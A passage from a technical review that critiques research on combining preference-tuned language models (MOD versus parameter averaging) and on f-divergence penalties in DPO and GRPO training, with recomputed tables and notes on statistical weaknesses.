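This pattern doesn't show that the power means are worse rules, because the α-divergence policies were weaker to begin with and the paper doesn't report results for combining them with the geometric mean. The differences are also small for a test with 200 prompts and no margins of error.

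HelpSteer is also a poor test of trade-offs because the three policies hardly specialized. Under reverse KL, the policy tuned for complexity scored 40.96 on complexity, and the policy tuned for helpfulness scored 40.81. Under Jensen-Shannon, the policy tuned for verbosity was the most helpful of the three. All the combination rules give the same result when the base policies agree, so this test provides little evidence about which rule handles conflict best.

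In one case, at α = 0.5, the three policies differed widely on verbosity. The helpfulness policy scored 35.21, while the other two scored 45.18 and 43.87. MOD scored 44.50, close to the two better policies, and parameter averaging scored 33.60, below all three.

### Why parameter averaging has no guarantee

Parameter averaging has a practical advantage over MOD because it produces a single network, so generating text takes no more compute than with one model. But averaging can give the best policy only if the best network for the mixed reward is some weighted average of the tuned networks. In their Theorem 2, Shi and colleagues construct cases where it is not. The theorem covers reverse KL, every non-barrier function, and barrier functions that meet a technical condition.

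The reverse-KL case has three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, three rewards that each give 1 to a different response, and β = 1. Each tuned network has two layers and raises the logit of the response its reward favors by 1, through a separate path with strength 1 in each layer. Averaging the networks with weights λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 multiplies each path's strength by its network's weight in both layers, so the logits become λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3².

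Suppose the user's weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The best policy then needs logits for the second and third responses that are 1/3 and 2/3 above the first. This requires λ_2 to be at least 0.58 and λ_3 to be at least 0.82, which cannot both hold because the λ weights must sum to one. Averaging the logits directly gives the best policy.

For other barrier functions, the proof uses a network with one linear layer. Averaging the parameters of such networks is the same as averaging their logits, which gives the geometric mixture. This part of the theorem also shows that the geometric mixture can be wrong under another penalty, even if the developer can adjust its exponents.

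An experiment with T5-large, an older language model, shows a related weakness of parameter averaging. Shi and colleagues tuned one copy for relevance and another for factuality, and parameter averaging performed about as well as MOD. They then reversed the signs of two sets of attention parameters in the last two layers of one copy. The network multiplies these parameters together, so the reversed signs cancel and its output stayed the same. Parameter averaging became noticeably worse, while MOD was unaffected because it uses only the models' outputs. Tuning two models from the same starting point is unlikely to reverse signs like this, so the failure is possible but not typical.

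### The headline results

The paper's best-known figure, a 12.8% improvement over parameter averaging, comes from a reverse-KL combination of Llama 2 7B models that Shi and colleagues tuned with PPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights, MOD had a weighted reward of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for parameter averaging. The percentage depends on the reward scale's zero point. Adding 1 to every score would leave the difference unchanged but reduce the improvement to 3.6%. MOD scored higher than parameter averaging at seven of the ten mixed weightings in the paper's table. It scored lower at the other three, which all had a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

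The last column below adds a comparison that the paper doesn't make, calculated from the same table. It shows the highest result that any single policy gets when the user's weights are applied to its scores.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | MOD | Parameter averaging | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.65 (humor) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
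| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humor) |

At all ten mixed weightings, some single policy has a higher weighted reward than MOD. This is consistent with the theory, because the geometric mixture maximizes reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, and a single policy can have a higher reward if it diverges further. For the theory to hold with equal weights and β = 0.1, for example, the humor policy's KL divergence would have to exceed the mixture's by at least 2.1 nats, assuming that training used the same reward scale. The paper reports no KL divergences, so readers can't check whether MOD's lower reward came with a smaller divergence from the reference policy.

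The other main result comes from combining three Tülu 2 models, tuned respectively for safety, response quality and coding. This experiment also uses the reverse-KL rule, and it treats the coding model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, as if it were the optimum for some reward. The reported gains of 7.9% to 33.3% are relative to the coding model alone. The largest gain is in grade-school mathematics, where the combination scored 44 and the coding model 33, but the other two models scored higher than the combination, at 45.5 and 49.5. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 21.95 on coding, lower than any of the three models.

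### What the tests leave out

Shi and colleagues report no results for forward KL, although their code includes a rule for it and that rule differs most from the geometric mixture in the earlier examples. They chose their four penalties based on the earlier f-DPO results, in which forward KL had the lowest accuracy.

The experiments also don't compare the geometric mixture with the matching rule on the same non-KL policies. Both methods may beat parameter averaging in the published plots because they combine predictions instead of parameters. Running the α = 0.5 policies through the reverse-KL branch of the code would provide this comparison without further training.

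All the scores for these non-KL policies come from reward models, which can be wrong. The only evidence that the output stays close to the reference policy is the example responses mentioned earlier. Shi and colleagues could also have reported each response's log-probability under the reference policy, since MOD's search problem is meant to maximize it and greedy search produces a single response to evaluate.

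### How well f-DPO learns preferences

A combination rule can only recover preferences that the base policies have learned. Wang and colleagues' f-DPO experiments suggest that policies learn much less under some penalties than under others. They tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Anthropic HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then generated 25 responses to each test prompt and measured how varied the responses were. In the table, self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

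| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the table as showing a trade-off between alignment and diversity. Accuracy is presumably the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implied reward, as in standard DPO code. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test with 256 pairs. In that case, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by one pair, and the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so forward KL's accuracy is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from random guessing.

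The forward-KL policy learned the comparisons poorly, which is why its implied rewards have low accuracy. The link function can't be the cause. Every link function is increasing, so the response with the higher implied reward is always the one whose probability has risen more (or fallen less) relative to the reference policy. Even the exact rule would get little useful information from two policies that learned this poorly.

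This also makes the diversity results harder to interpret. A policy that has learned little may have kept its diversity because it stayed close to the reference policy. The table has only one row for each penalty, so it doesn't show whether reverse KL with a larger β would give the same diversity at the same accuracy. A fair comparison would vary β for every penalty and compare the policies at equal accuracy.

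Wang and colleagues compared reward against divergence in a simpler task. GPT-2-large writes film reviews, and a classifier rewards positive sentiment. f-DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence. Reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences in between.

PPO was also unstable when its reward included a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, because these penalties varied too much for the value function to learn. Putting the penalty in a separate loss term worked better. Developers who train non-KL base policies with reinforcement learning would probably need to do the same.

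The calibration experiments measured how well a model's confidence in choosing between two responses matched its accuracy. Calibration error rose during training under every penalty, and a larger β limited the increase. Wang and colleagues also prove that the calibration errors of two policies differ by at most 2√(2 · KL), averaged over prompts. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.125 nats, which is very small for whole responses.

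### Divergences in reinforcement learning

Later comparisons mostly concern reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that finds only one approach may have a high pass@1 but gain little from more attempts.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute much of this loss of variety to reverse KL. After training with reverse KL or no penalty, their models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. They propose forward KL or Jensen-Shannon instead, and report that these give higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO in mathematics and database queries. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

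However, their method changes more than the divergence. It separates the prompts that the reference policy answers almost perfectly from the harder ones. The policy learns from the reward alone on the hard prompts and from the penalty alone on the easy ones, using stored correct answers from the reference policy for the latter. Li and colleagues describe the training on easy prompts as rehearsal of the model's existing knowledge. The improvement could come from the rehearsal, the removal of the penalty on hard prompts or the choice of divergence.

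This design also makes the resulting policies unsuitable for the exact combination rule. The rule assumes that each policy balances a reward against a penalty on the same prompt, but no prompt here has both.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reaches the opposite conclusion about mathematics. The table gives the paper's pass@16 results on Qwen3-1.7B-Base for both directions of KL, each estimated with the same type of estimator.

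| Benchmark | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.62% | 84.82% |
| AIME24 | 22.32% | 32.23% |
| AIME25 | 18.94% | 11.76% |
| AMC23 | 70.55% | 79.16% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.05% | 58.57% |
| MinervaMath | 46.37% | 48.02% |

Reverse KL scored highest on five of the six benchmarks, even though pass@16 favors varied answers. But the result depends on details of the method. Subtracting an average penalty from the training signal lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score to 68.27%, below forward KL's 75.21%, but raised its AIME25 score to 19.89%.

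The two papers may disagree partly because they estimate forward KL differently. Li and colleagues draw samples from the reference policy, so they can detect a solution that the tuned policy no longer produces. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* estimates forward KL from the tuned policy's own samples. If the tuned policy has almost stopped producing a solution, that solution will rarely appear in the samples, and the estimated penalty will not reflect its disappearance, which forward KL is supposed to prevent. Neither paper tests this explanation.

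Kruszewski and colleagues found a trade-off between pass@256 and pass@1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and tested it on 200 problems. Divergences closer to forward KL gave the best pass@256, while those very close to reverse KL matched standard reinforcement learning on pass@1. These are divergences from a target distribution, so the results don't directly apply to penalties that keep a model close to the reference policy.

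Among the baselines, GRPO without a KL term turned many hard problems into unsolved ones, whereas GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty (β = 0.1) kept most of them solvable. This is evidence against the claim that reverse KL itself causes the loss of variety, and it fits the earlier theoretical result that β can matter more than the direction of KL.

Combining policies trained with GRPO raises another complication, whichever divergence is used. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, this amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct response. The reward implied by an optimal policy is therefore scaled by 1/√(p(1 − p)), using the policy's own p for each prompt. This factor is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds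 99% of the time, so its influence on the combination would vary about fivefold between these two prompts, even with the same user weights.
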